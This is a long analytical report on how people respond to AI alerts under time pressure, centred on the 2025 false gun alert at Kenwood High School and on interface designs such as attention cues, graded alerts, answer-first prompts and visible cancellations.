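All of these police experiments used spoken or written information. No published experiment appears to have given police officers an AI weapon alert before a split-second decision to shoot. The closest test used trainee military officers. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian cadets filmed encounters of about 20 seconds each (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The cadets played gunners protecting a patrol from 500 metres away and clicked a mouse to shoot. Some clips carried boxes and labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

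Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. The cadets seem to have relied on what they saw for themselves, perhaps because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be inaccurate. But this is weak evidence that AI labels are harmless. In one of the two sets of clips, the cadets made the correct decision about 95% of the time, which left little for a label to change. The estimates were also imprecise. For the sharper clips in that set, the data are compatible with correct labels doing anything from lowering the odds of a correct decision by about a quarter to more than tripling them.

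An American experiment had the opposite result. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 people to play drone operators. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had. A humanlike robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people changed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

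The most likely reason for the contrast is that the cadets had better evidence of their own. They could watch the man throughout, while Holbrook's participants had only a memory of something they had barely seen. An officer in poor light with a second to decide is probably closer to the position of Holbrook's participants. But the robot spoke after people had already answered, so the study tested whether they took advice, not whether expecting a threat changed what they saw. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), military cadets and members of the public identified aircraft, and they also received AI recommendations after giving a first answer.

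Taylor's findings apply best when an alert reaches officers by radio. Officers may hear "He appears to be holding a gun" without knowing whether the report came from a neighbour or a camera, as could happen after a school gun alert like the one in Baltimore County in 2025. Knowing that it came from software might make them more sceptical or less, but no experiment has measured this effect.

The findings apply less well to an alert that draws a box around a person's hand on the display of an officer's glasses. The box could direct the officer's eyes to the right place and help them identify the object. But a label reading "gun" could also lead them to conclude that the object is a gun before they have looked properly. The alert might appear when the object is already in view, leaving no time for the caution that moved the starting point in Johnson's experiments.

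The balance of good and harm would also depend on the share of alerts that are right. Suppose officers reacted to every alert as Johnson's officers reacted to the written warnings. Per thousand people described as armed, warnings that are right 75% of the time would lead to about 21 more mistaken shootings and 79 fewer failures to shoot an armed person, compared with no weapon warning. If only 9% were right, as with the scanners in New York's subway, there would be about 76 more mistaken shootings and 9 fewer failures. These rates come from people pressing buttons in response to photographs, so they can't be used to predict the number of shootings on a street, but at any similar rates the balance would still shift from fewer errors to more as the share of correct alerts fell. Officers who got false alerts every week would probably learn to discount them, but an officer who gets one gun alert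 in a career would have no chance to.

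## How one false alert passes through a chain of people

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, went to Kenwood High School after a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. They drew their guns on four teenagers who were waiting for a ride home after football practice, handcuffed them and searched them. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating Doritos. None of the teenagers had a gun. The report had started with an AI alert from a school camera, and three officials had looked at it and cancelled it 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

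Only the officers had to decide in seconds. Everyone before them had minutes, and that is where most of the mistakes happened.

### From 7:04 to 7:23 p.m.

The software came from Omnilert, whose monitoring staff look at flagged images before the district gets them. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety should then validate or cancel the alert, and notify the police only if they validate it. Principals and some other staff receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes". The Baltimore Banner reported that fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department.

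The times below are the district's. The last column is a judgement about what would have worked, and not an official finding.

| Time and person | What they saw or heard | What was missing | What would have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:04, Omnilert's monitoring staff | An object at a student's hip, sticking out slightly beyond the fingers | A clear view of the object | A second camera angle or a longer clip |
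| 7:05–7:06, two school safety officials and one from the police | The alert, which they correctly cancelled | Any sign of who had read the cancellation | A phone call to the principal |
| By 7:17, the principal | A text message, a video and an enlarged still | The cancellation, and an answer from safety staff | The word "cancelled" across the image itself |
| 7:17, the school's police officer | The principal's report | Whether safety staff had validated the alert | Asking them before calling the precinct |
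| After 7:17, the local precinct | The school officer's call | The cancellation, which had gone to others in the department | A call to the police official who had helped cancel it |
| 7:23, the first officers | A report of a weapon, then a group of teenagers | That the report came from software and that reviewers had rejected it | A dispatcher who passed on the source |

The principal, Kate Smith, told state investigators that she had opened the link in the text message, watched the video and tried to contact safety staff. She noticed the cancellation only after the police told her they had cleared the school grounds. The Baltimore Banner reported that a district spokesperson first said Smith had followed protocol. The district later said it expects administrators to deal directly with central security staff.

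Smith's decision to tell someone is easier to defend than what followed. She had seen a picture that might have shown a gun, and keeping quiet about a real gun could have led to deaths. Asking an officer to take a look would have taken little effort. But school was over for the day, so the school's officer phoned the precinct. A request for a second opinion turned into an armed response, though nobody in between seems to have decided that the evidence justified one.

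### What the state found and what the students allege

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported on its investigation in November 2025, and *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) gives the report's main figures. Omnilert's monitoring service removed 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years required anyone to notify the police. So out of every 10,000 objects the software flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required notifying the police.

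The inspector general found that a person who enlarged the image or watched the video on a phone could overlook the cancellation message, which fits Smith's account. Investigators also found that the school system's procedures allowed people to pass cancelled alerts to the police as if they were live threats. The district said it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but had no attendance logs to prove it. The inspector general recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and replacing text messages with the Omnilert app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations.

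Principals get little practice with alerts on the job. The Baltimore Banner reported "thousands" of alerts since 2023. If that means 3,000, the district's 165 schools averaged about 18 each in two years, or fewer than one a month. That is probably too few for a principal to learn how rarely an alert matters, or to get used to checking whether it was canceled.

The inspector general also concluded that the software had shown no bias, because it looks at objects and takes no account of race. But software with no information about race can still make more mistakes about objects in dark-skinned hands, for example if its developers trained it on few such images. Comparing false alerts between groups of students would be a better test. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have reported the boys if they had been white, a question that inspecting the software cannot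 answer.

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. Their claims go further than the inspector general's findings, and no court has ruled on them. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) alleges that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun, and that Omnilert's staff, the principal and the police all missed or ignored clear evidence that there was none. It also alleges that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. According to Matthews, the complaint also alleges that Smith sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original footage. The students want damages and a court order barring the county from using such software until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations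 (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Omnilert*).

The complaint also claims that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. The inspector general's figure does not quite support this, because an alert can be correct, or at least useful, without requiring the police. Matthews notes that some alerts involved replica weapons. But the figure is strong evidence that a 90% score does not mean a 90% chance of a gun. If it did, and most forwarded alerts had scores like that, about nine in ten of them should have involved a gun, but the true share was evidently far lower. Scores of this kind usually measure how closely an object resembles a gun, without accounting for how rare guns are in what the cameras record.

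Omnilert apologised to the students but defended the system. In a statement quoted in WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026), the company said that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome," so the software sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people. It added that those people had cancelled the alert within about two minutes and that everyone who received it was notified. Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reported that the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, had defended the system in October 2025, within days of the incident. A county councilman said the following week that the district and the police had shown him examples in which Omnilert had helped prevent bad outcomes, though the joint statement describes none of them.

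The company has a point about the threshold, because a system in which almost every alert is false can still be well set if a missed gun is thousands of times worse than a wasted review. The human review also reached the right answer quickly. But it could protect the students only if everyone able to call the police knew the result, and a message can arrive without anyone reading it. Omnilert also quotes the inspector general, Richard Henry, as telling a radio station that "this system works 100% of the time". He can't have meant that the alerts are always right, and nobody has counted the guns that the cameras missed.

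### What an extra reviewer adds

At least six people handled the Kenwood alert between the camera and the officers. That many people could provide a lot of protection if each had separate evidence and made independent mistakes. If each reviewer mistakenly passed one false alert in five, two reviewers would both pass only one in 25, and three would all pass only one in 125.

Reviewers usually look at the same image, though, and a bag that looks like a gun to one of them will probably look like a gun to the next. If each reviewer passes a share $p$ of false alerts, the chance that two both pass one is

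$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes. At zero, this is the product of two independent checks. At one, the reviewers always make the same mistakes and the second adds nothing.

The numbers in the next table are illustrative. One false alert in five is a convincing look-alike that fools 80% of reviewers. The others fool 5%, so each reviewer working alone still passes 20% of false alerts overall. In the last column, reviewers also know that the person before them passed the alert, and half the time they simply go along with that decision.

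| False alerts that get through, per thousand | Independent evidence | Same image | Same image and the earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Two reviewers | 40 | 130 | 165 |
| Three reviewers | 8 | 103 | 141 |

Three reviewers with independent evidence let through 8 false alerts per thousand. When they see the same image and the earlier verdict, they let through 141, not much better than one reviewer working alone. At Kenwood, checking the live camera feed or looking out of the school's front door would probably have helped more than having another person study the still.

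The police came even though three reviewers had got it right by 7:06, so correlated mistakes can't explain the response. The reviewers could cancel the alert but couldn't stop anyone else from acting on it. If those three were among the 15 recipients, 12 others could still have set off a response. Suppose each of the 12 had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of overlooking any given cancellation and calling the police. Over 3,000 cancelled alerts, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 97%. An organisation with very careful staff can therefore still expect an incident like Kenwood sooner or later, because it sends so many alerts to so many people.

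Sending alerts to fewer people reduces this risk, but it can also remove a principal who could overrule the reviewers when they wrongly cancel an alert about a real gun. Suppose three independent reviewers each pass 20% of false alerts and wrongly dismiss 10% of real guns. If all three must agree before anyone calls the police, fewer than 1% of false alerts get through, but the reviewers dismiss 27% of real guns. If any one of them can make the call, they dismiss only 0.1% of real guns, but 49% of false alerts lead to a police call. Rearranging the same people reduces one error by increasing the other, so reducing both requires better evidence.

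### Doubt, corrections and borrowed confidence

By the time the alert reached the officers, it had become "a suspicious person with a weapon". The district's timeline doesn't indicate that anyone told them it came from software or that reviewers had rejected it. Before police shot Tamir Rice, a dispatcher similarly left out a caller's remark that his pistol was probably fake. Each person who passes on a warning has a reason to shorten it and can easily drop a word like "possible". The shortened warning then sounds like an eyewitness account. In Taylor's simulator, a false report of that kind more than doubled the share of officers who shot a man holding a phone.

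Retelling can also make a report seem better supported than it is. The principal, the school's officer and the precinct all relied on one picture. An officer who hears that a principal and a colleague are both worried may reasonably think that each has separate evidence, when only one of them looked at the alert or both looked at the same picture.

At Kenwood, the correction existed 11 minutes before the principal called anyone. It went out through Omnilert's notifications, but the alarm then spread by telephone, and the notifications could not reach the people who heard it that way. The three reviewers had no reason to phone the precinct because they didn't know it had heard about the alert. A correction has to reach everyone who has heard the alarm, including people the sender doesn't know about, so it is more practical for the last person in the chain to call the source before sending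 armed officers.

There is less evidence that each person assumed somebody else had checked. Omnilert's statement comes closest. The company openly designs its software to be permissive because trained people will review the results, which is sensible as long as the reviewers know the software is permissive. A principal who hears that the company's staff have looked at an image may take their approval to mean that it probably shows a gun, when they meant only that they couldn't rule one out. The public record doesn't establish what Smith or the precinct assumed.

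A live face-recognition stop in London tests these explanations on a much shorter chain. In February 2024, a Metropolitan Police camera near London Bridge station wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a person on the force's watch list. According to the account Thompson gave when he challenged the technology in the High Court, officers detained him, asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, even though he showed them identification. They eventually let him go. No cancellation was lost here, and the officers who received the alert were also the human check. But doubt was still lost, because a resemblance between two photographs became a claim that Thompson was a wanted man. The officers also had far better evidence than anyone at Kenwood, since they could talk to him and look at his documents. A wanted man might deny everything too, so Thompson's denial alone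 was weak evidence, but his identification should have counted for more than it seems to have done at first. If the officers did give it too little weight, this was automation bias, and shortening the chain would not have prevented it.

An official trial gives some idea of how well officers filter such matches. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, followed six of the force's early deployments. The software produced 42 matches that the researchers could analyse. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26, but lost four of those people in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 were the wrong person. If all 16 rejected matches were also wrong, officers caught only about half of the false matches. The software has improved since then, and the force later counted 10 false alerts in a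 year, but officers still compare much the same two pictures that the software has just compared.

Court records from Detroit describe a clearer case of a second check that added almost nothing. In 2019, face-recognition software linked an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams to blurred video of a shop theft. The investigation was slow and involved no live alert. Detectives sought confirmation by showing a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. But the contractor had seen the theft only on the same video. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed not to arrest people solely on the basis of a photo line-up that follows directly from a face-recognition search, which in effect means police need evidence that doesn't come from the original match.

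### The gun that raised no alert

In January 2025, nine months before the Kenwood alert, a 17-year-old student opened fire at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killing 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. The school was using Omnilert's software, but it did not detect his handgun. School officials said he had not been close enough to the cameras for the software to recognise the weapon.

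In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the firm that installed and maintained the system. According to Matthews, the complaint alleges that the system was working but failed to identify the gun before the first shots, and that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and whether the weapon is visible. No court has established that these allegations are true.

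Human reviewers can't correct a miss of this kind because they see only what the software flags, and they may reject real guns that it does flag. If software flags 70% of guns and a reviewer correctly passes on 95% of those, about 67% lead to a warning. Requiring a second, equally accurate reviewer to agree would lower that to about 63%. A lower detection threshold would help only where the camera has some view of the weapon. If the officials were right about the distance, Antioch needed a better-placed camera or a person at the door more than a more sensitive detector.

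Omnilert argues that a missed gun is the worst outcome. That supports sending doubtful images to reviewers, but it doesn't show how many guns the software never flags. School shootings are too rare to provide that number. Airports have the same problem with bombs, so they insert test images into their baggage scans. Schools could do something similar by having police carry unloaded guns past the cameras at various distances, in daylight and after dark, when no students are in the building.

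## Interface methods: what to show, when, and how strongly

The principal of Kenwood High School had about 13 minutes between the alert and her report to the school's police officer, while an officer who gets a gun alert in a pair of glasses may have one second. A display that suits one of them could be useless to the other, because nearly everything a designer can add to an alert takes time to read, check or answer, which leaves less time to decide.

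### Where to look or what to do

An attention cue is an alert about when or where to look, such as a frame on an X-ray image. An action cue is an alert about what to do, such as "open this bag". Chess is good for comparing the two because the software's advice is almost always right and it's easy to measure how well people play afterwards.

In 2025, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues reported a study comparing two kinds of software help with no help. About 300 players from 55 countries took part, including 36 with master titles. In some games, the software showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked the same moments as critical but left the player to find the move. In the rest, players had no help.

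Action cues, which reveal the best move, and attention cues, which only mark a position as critical, were both better than no help. Action cues improved the cued move more, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. After an attention cue, players thought harder about the cued move and played better afterwards. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of action cues from attention cues alone. Weaker players got less, since knowing that a position is critical doesn't help much if you can't work out how to respond.

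Poulidis and colleagues think the action cues broke players' concentration and reduced their effort. The board positions players reached by following the cues may also be to blame. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) points out that an engine's best move may be best only if equally good moves follow, and a human may not find them. A player who copies it can end up in a strong position without knowing how to play it. Similarly, a call-taker could follow a prompt to start resuscitation instructions and then not know how to handle a caller who can't carry them out.

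The 70% figure can be used to estimate roughly how accurate an action cue needs to be. Suppose an expert finds the right move half the time without help and always copies an action cue. Perfect advice would raise that to 100%, and an attention cue with 70% of the benefit would raise it to 85%. The action cue is then better only if its advice is right more than 85% of the time. For an expert who is already right 80% of the time, the advice would have to be right more than 94% of the time. This estimate assumes that the attention cue still marks the right moments, but a badly timed one usually only makes the expert look unnecessarily.

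Poulidis and colleagues recommend reliable action cues when speed matters more than reflection, such as when a pilot must change course to avoid a collision. For drivers, though, a bar that signalled only when to look worked as fast as a ring around the hazard, and it could not point them to the wrong side of the road.

A label that reads "gun" doesn't instruct an officer to shoot, but it could still sway what the officer sees. A plain box around the person's hands seems safer, but nobody appears to have compared the two. In the closest study, *Trustworthy AI and Mixed Reality in Police Interventions*, Brännström, García Laredo and colleagues (2026) had 39 Swedish and Catalan officers wear headsets during a training exercise, then asked them what information they would want, when and in what form. The officers' answers can guide a design, but they can't show whether it would improve an officer's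 decisions.

### Showing how sure the machine is

A yes-or-no alert hides whether a score barely passed the threshold or far exceeded it. A graded alert shows some of this, for example with the words "warning" and "danger". Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared the two in a simulated subway checkpoint where students had nine seconds per image and 30% of the bags held a forbidden item. When the software was right 90% of the time, its messages had these meanings:

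| Message | Images out of 100 | Share with a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no: "danger" | 34 | 79% |
| Yes-or-no: "safe" | 66 | 5% |
| Graded: "danger" | 27 | 89% |
| Graded: "warning" | 7 | 43% |
| Graded: "possible safe" | 9 | 22% |
| Graded: "safe" | 57 | 2% |

The students were worse at telling threats from harmless objects with graded alerts than with yes-or-no ones, even though the graded alerts contain all the information in the yes-or-no ones. A student could treat "warning" as "danger" and "possible safe" as "safe", so an ideal observer would do at least as well with graded alerts. The students' $d'$, which measures how well someone tells threats from harmless objects, was about 2.8 with yes-or-no alerts and 1.87 with graded ones. The software alone scored 2.56. With less reliable software, right 70% or 80% of the time, the type of alert made no significant difference.

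Only six students worked at each level of reliability, so one or two confused people could have produced much of this result. But results from other experiments also conflict. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) cite earlier studies in which three-level alerts worked better than low-threshold yes-or-no alarms, because people responded differently to each level and got better at separating true alerts from false ones. They also suggest that people given four levels might treat the lowest two alike. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no benefit from a third level when student pilots watched for other aircraft while doing a tracking task.

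The best evidence from real work is discouraging, because Swedish ambulance dispatchers followed the software's low-confidence orange marks almost as often as its more accurate red ones. People see a colour almost instantly but take longer to decide what to do differently because of it, and the dispatchers' only decision was which patient got the ambulance.

Grades would probably help more if each one called for a different action, such as asking about breathing after a weak cardiac arrest alert and sending an ambulance after a strong one. The dispatcher would not have to turn "73%" into a decision while a caller was shouting. This fits the finding that three levels helped when people responded to each differently, but nobody has tested it on emergency calls.

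### The raw picture beside the verdict

A person who can see the evidence behind an alert can check the alert instead of just obeying or ignoring it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) measured the effect of having this option in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. Students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were correct, depending on the group.

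In the first experiment, students could not check whether an alarm was correct. Of the 35 whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ended up ignoring more than 90% of them. In the second experiment, 80 other students could open an image that always showed the container's true condition. These students rarely ignored alarms. In the two groups with the worst alarms, only two of 32 students ignored more than half, and most checked almost every one.

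Students responded correctly to 98% of alarms when only one in ten was right, but to 87% when nine in ten were right, because they checked the unreliable alarms and tended to obey the reliable ones. This is encouraging for software that looks for rare dangers, since most of its alerts are false.

Each check took about eight seconds, during which students could not order supplies. Students whose alarms were right half the time or less completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Checking time is easier to judge per real fault than per alarm. If one alarm in ten is right, staff spend 80 seconds checking for every fault they find. If one in a hundred is right, they spend more than 13 minutes. A school's monitoring company can pay someone to do that, but a call-taker working alone doesn't have the time.

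Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds changed little, but another experiment found that the benefit depended on how much other work students had. In Wiczorek and Meyer's *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, systems prone to false alarms led people to re-check more often when the risk seemed high, whether or not an alarm had sounded.

The plant's images were also perfectly reliable, unlike a school camera's. Airport screeners can always see the raw X-ray and still dismiss correct frames, because a bomb inside a laptop is hard to recognise. The Kenwood principal had both a still and a video. A picture is a useful check only if it can show whether the alert is right, so a second camera angle may help more than a larger copy of the first.

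### Asking for the person's own answer first

People who commit to an answer before seeing the machine's answer have to use their own evidence. Students reading mammograms missed fewer cancers when they answered first. Answering first takes time, however, and Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) measured how much in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*.

In their main experiment, 316 people worked through logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, each with a brief reason. Half the participants worked with an on-screen timer that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle. An acceptable medicine scored half a point. With the timer, the results were:

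| | Average time | Average score | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 44 s | 51% | – |
| AI's answer first | 41 s | 74% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 55 s | 76% | 44% |

People who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation followed a smaller share of its inferior or wrong advice, but their scores were not significantly higher. Rejecting a bad recommendation helps only if you then find a better answer. Answering first also took 14 seconds longer. At these rates, someone working for 20 minutes would score about 22 points if they saw the AI's answer first, 17 if they answered first and 14 without AI. If patients are waiting, showing the recommendation immediately could do more good overall, even though it misleads people more often.

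Without the timer, the order made no significant difference to time, score or reliance on bad advice. The benefits of answering first therefore appeared mainly under time pressure, when people can least spare the extra seconds.

One compromise is to have people answer before seeing the AI's answer only when this is likely to help. Swaroop and colleagues split people who had received a random mixture of arrangements into two halves by how often they followed bad advice. Under time pressure, the half who followed it more often scored 55% on hard puzzles when the AI's answer came first and 70% when they answered first. The other half scored about the same either way and were faster when the AI's answer came first. This was an exploratory analysis of small groups, so the 15-point gain may well be an overestimate.

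A working system could use people's early behaviour to identify who relies on it too much, because behaviour in the first half of the experiment predicted behaviour in the second. Personality questionnaires did not predict it reliably. But people may keep their old habits for a while after the display changes. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people who had worked with a timer kept answering quickly after it disappeared. Later work, including Narayanan's proposal to consider whether someone can follow up on the advice, has extended the idea of adapting help to the person, but it was tested in chess.

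When people answer before seeing the AI's advice, very short deadlines might lead them to ignore that advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which less time for the first look did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, while less time to reconsider usually reduced it. The second result fits poorly with the conclusion Hou and colleagues draw from earlier studies, that people follow advice less blindly when they have more time afterwards. One possible reason is that people with only a moment to reconsider keep their first answer, whether or not the advice is good.

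A gentler option is to delay the alert, which doesn't require a formal answer from the dispatcher. The Copenhagen software could wait 15 seconds and alert the dispatcher only if they hadn't recognised the cardiac arrest by then. If each minute of delay reduces survival by 10%, the wait would reduce it by about 2.5% for patients whose arrest was still unrecognised.

A delay also makes the alerts look less accurate, because it mostly removes correct ones that the dispatcher no longer needs. On the Copenhagen recordings, if the software had kept its false alarms but flagged only the arrests that dispatchers missed, the share of alerts that were right would have fallen from one in five to about one in 26. Dispatchers who saw that record could reasonably start to discount the alerts, so a delayed system would need to show them the correct alerts that it held back, perhaps in a summary at the end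 of the shift.

### Pauses, questions and reasons to doubt

Some designers deliberately make an alert harder to accept. The simplest way is to disable the "accept" button for a few seconds, but forcing people to wait did not make them search more thoroughly for rare targets.

*Reflection machines* give people questions to consider during the pause. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes them as asking, for example, why the system made a recommendation, what else could explain the evidence and what the system may have overlooked. *Defeaters* are displayed reasons to doubt a recommendation. An undercutting defeater challenges the evidence behind the recommendation. For a gun alert, it could be a note that "the object is 40 metres from the camera". A rebutting defeater is evidence for a different conclusion, such as a second frame in which the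 object bends.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias that may need different remedies. In the weak kind, a person never looks at evidence that contradicts the machine, while in the strong kind, the person sees that evidence and defers anyway. Showing the raw information beside the alert should help with the weak kind, as it did in the simulated plant. It may not help much when a nurse has noticed that a patient looks grey but assumes the software is right. A defeater might help that nurse, because it presents the doubt as coming from the system itself.

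These are philosophical arguments for a design, and the paper reports no experiment of its own. It acknowledges that decisions within seconds may leave no room for reflection, that too many defeaters would overload people, and that users could learn to click through the questions. To prevent clicking through, it suggests varying the questions and responding to what the user writes. That might keep a doctor engaged over a difficult diagnosis, but a call-taker can't hold a written conversation with software while talking to a caller. Some reflection could happen earlier, for instance when a police team decides before an operation what evidence would be enough to stop someone.

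Whether friction is worth its time depends heavily on how often alerts are right. Let $p$ be that share, $t$ the seconds that the extra step takes, and $c$ the harm done by each second of delay when the danger is real. Suppose that people would otherwise act on every alert, that the step prevents a share $g$ of the wrong responses, and that each wrong response does harm $C_F$. The step is worthwhile if

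$$(1-p)\,g\,C_F>p\,c\,t$$

Suppose that asking people a question before they respond to an alert delays them by 30 seconds and stops half of all wrong responses. If one alert in a hundred is right, the question is worth asking unless the delay in a real emergency does about 50 times as much harm as one wrong response. If nine alerts in ten are right, it is worth asking only if the delay does less than about one-eighteenth as much harm as a wrong response. Such friction therefore suits alerts that are mostly false, provided it does not also stop people from acting on the true ones.

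Requiring people to justify a decision can add social pressure to time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues cite research in which both time pressure and social pressure severely impaired decisions by people who scored high on neuroticism or agreeableness. A box where officers must explain a decision to a supervisor could therefore make some of them more careful and others worse at deciding. If only officers who override the machine have to fill it in, agreeing with the machine also becomes easier than overriding it. Requiring a reason either way would at least avoid that bias toward agreement.

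### Explanations that persuade without helping

Explaining why the software raised an alert has often failed to prevent blind reliance, even though it should help people spot bad reasons. Jovchevski and colleagues cite studies in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes made them accept more.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues investigated why. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. About half also saw which features of the car, such as its mileage, had pushed the AI's estimate up or down. The researchers had manipulated the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time.

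On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from wrong to right 0.6 times, so the AI did more harm than good. Participants who found the system more transparent followed more wrong advice overall. They also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice. When the researchers controlled for these attitudes, perceived transparency was associated with following less wrong advice. Participants who found the system more transparent also followed more correct advice, but none of the separate associations was significant for correct advice.

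The experiment doesn't establish that explanations made people more likely to switch to a wrong answer. The correlation between the two was only 0.105, which is not statistically significant for 200 people. The researchers randomised who saw an explanation, but not who found the system transparent, trusted it or held it responsible. People who are easily impressed by software may do all three and also follow bad advice. The experiment does suggest that feeling you understand a system gives little protection against its mistakes.

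The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* likewise did not detectably improve how people handled the AI's errors, although people followed its correct advice more often. Such explanations work as arguments for the AI's answer, so they can be useful if the AI is usually right, but they don't ensure that users will notice when it is wrong.

Matschak's participants took more than a minute per car. At about four words a second, reading even a 12-word explanation takes three seconds, which is most of the time a driver has and all of the time an officer has. An explanation may still save time if checking it is quicker than solving the problem. In the alien puzzles, the AI named a symptom that led to its choice, and participants could look for that symptom on the screen. Under time pressure, people with this help scored far higher than people without AI. However, no group saw the recommendation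 without an explanation, so the recommendation alone may account for the difference.

During an emergency call, the alert might similarly appear beside the caller's words, "he's making a snoring noise." A dispatcher can check the quote against memory in a second or two and knows what to ask next. A chart of how much each word contributed to the score would probably take longer to read than the call allows.

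### Fewer alerts, and corrections people can see

Control rooms show what happens when nothing limits the number of alarms. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton cites an estimate that a major incident at a nuclear power station could set off between 50 and 300 alarms a minute, which leaves an operator between 0.2 and 1.2 seconds for each. In a 1983 plant study he also cites, only 7% of alarms led an operator to act. He attributes such problems partly to designs that give every measurement its own indicator, so one fault can light up a whole panel.

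Merging those alarms into one message saves time without raising the threshold. Five cameras that detect the same umbrella should produce one alert with five pictures, which would also give the reviewer more angles. But software may also merge separate events that look like one. If two people enter a school together and only one is armed, a merged alert that shows the unarmed person first could have the same effect as a frame drawn around the wrong object in a suitcase.

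Raising the threshold is riskier because it creates misses. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiment, student pilots complied less with alerts as false ones became more common, but did better at their other task. The researchers concluded that a system with four false alarms for every miss was justified because the consequences of a miss were so serious. A simulator study of students can't establish the right ratio for a hospital, but it suggests that reducing false alarms is not an improvement in itself.

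People may also follow rare advice more readily, including when it is wrong. When Swaroop's participants had no timer, they followed bad advice significantly more often if the AI gave its answer first on only some of the puzzles than if it did so on all of them. The difference disappeared under time pressure, when people already relied heavily on the AI. Showing fewer alerts could therefore make staff more responsive without making them better at telling true alerts from false ones.

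Once an alert has gone out, a correction may be the most valuable thing the system can show. Suppose an alert has a 1% chance of showing a real gun, and a reviewer rejects 80% of false alerts but only 5% of real guns. A rejection divides the odds of a gun by 16, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 1,600. Anyone who sees only the picture is missing the rejection, which is much stronger evidence.

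To prevent another hidden cancellation like the one at Kenwood, the system should put the word "cancelled" across the picture and the video, and send the cancellation by every route that carried the alarm. Until the review ends, the picture should be marked "under review", because people may otherwise take the absence of a cancellation as confirmation. A reference number would help when the alarm spreads by phone, because a police precinct could look up the current status before sending officers.

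A prominent cancellation can also cause automation bias. A principal who recognises a real pistol might say nothing because the screen shows that experts have rejected the alert. The display therefore needs a quick way to dispute the cancellation, such as a button that calls the reviewer. For people who receive alerts only for awareness, it may be better to hold the message until the review is over. At Kenwood, the wait would have been about two minutes, and the principal would never have received an alarm that others had already rejected. But if the gun had been real, she would have had two fewer minutes to lock the doors.

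The table matches these methods to the time available. "Experiment" means a study supports the entry at roughly that speed, usually in a different job. "Inference" means the entry is based on the arguments above or on evidence from a different time scale.

| Method | Under two seconds | Seconds to a minute | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention cue | Signal when to look (experiment: drivers) | Mark critical moments, mainly for experienced staff (experiment: chess) | Mark what needs a closer look (inference) |
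| Action cue | Only if it is almost always right (inference) | Show it at once if speed matters more than catching every error (experiment: timed puzzles) | Use it where following a wrong cue costs little (experiment: Swedish ambulance dispatch) |
| Graded alert | Leave it out (inference) | Test it on staff first (experiments conflict) | Give each level its own action (inference) |
| Raw picture | Leave it out, as there is no time to check (inference) | Show it if it can settle the matter (experiment: simulated plant) | Add a second view (inference) |
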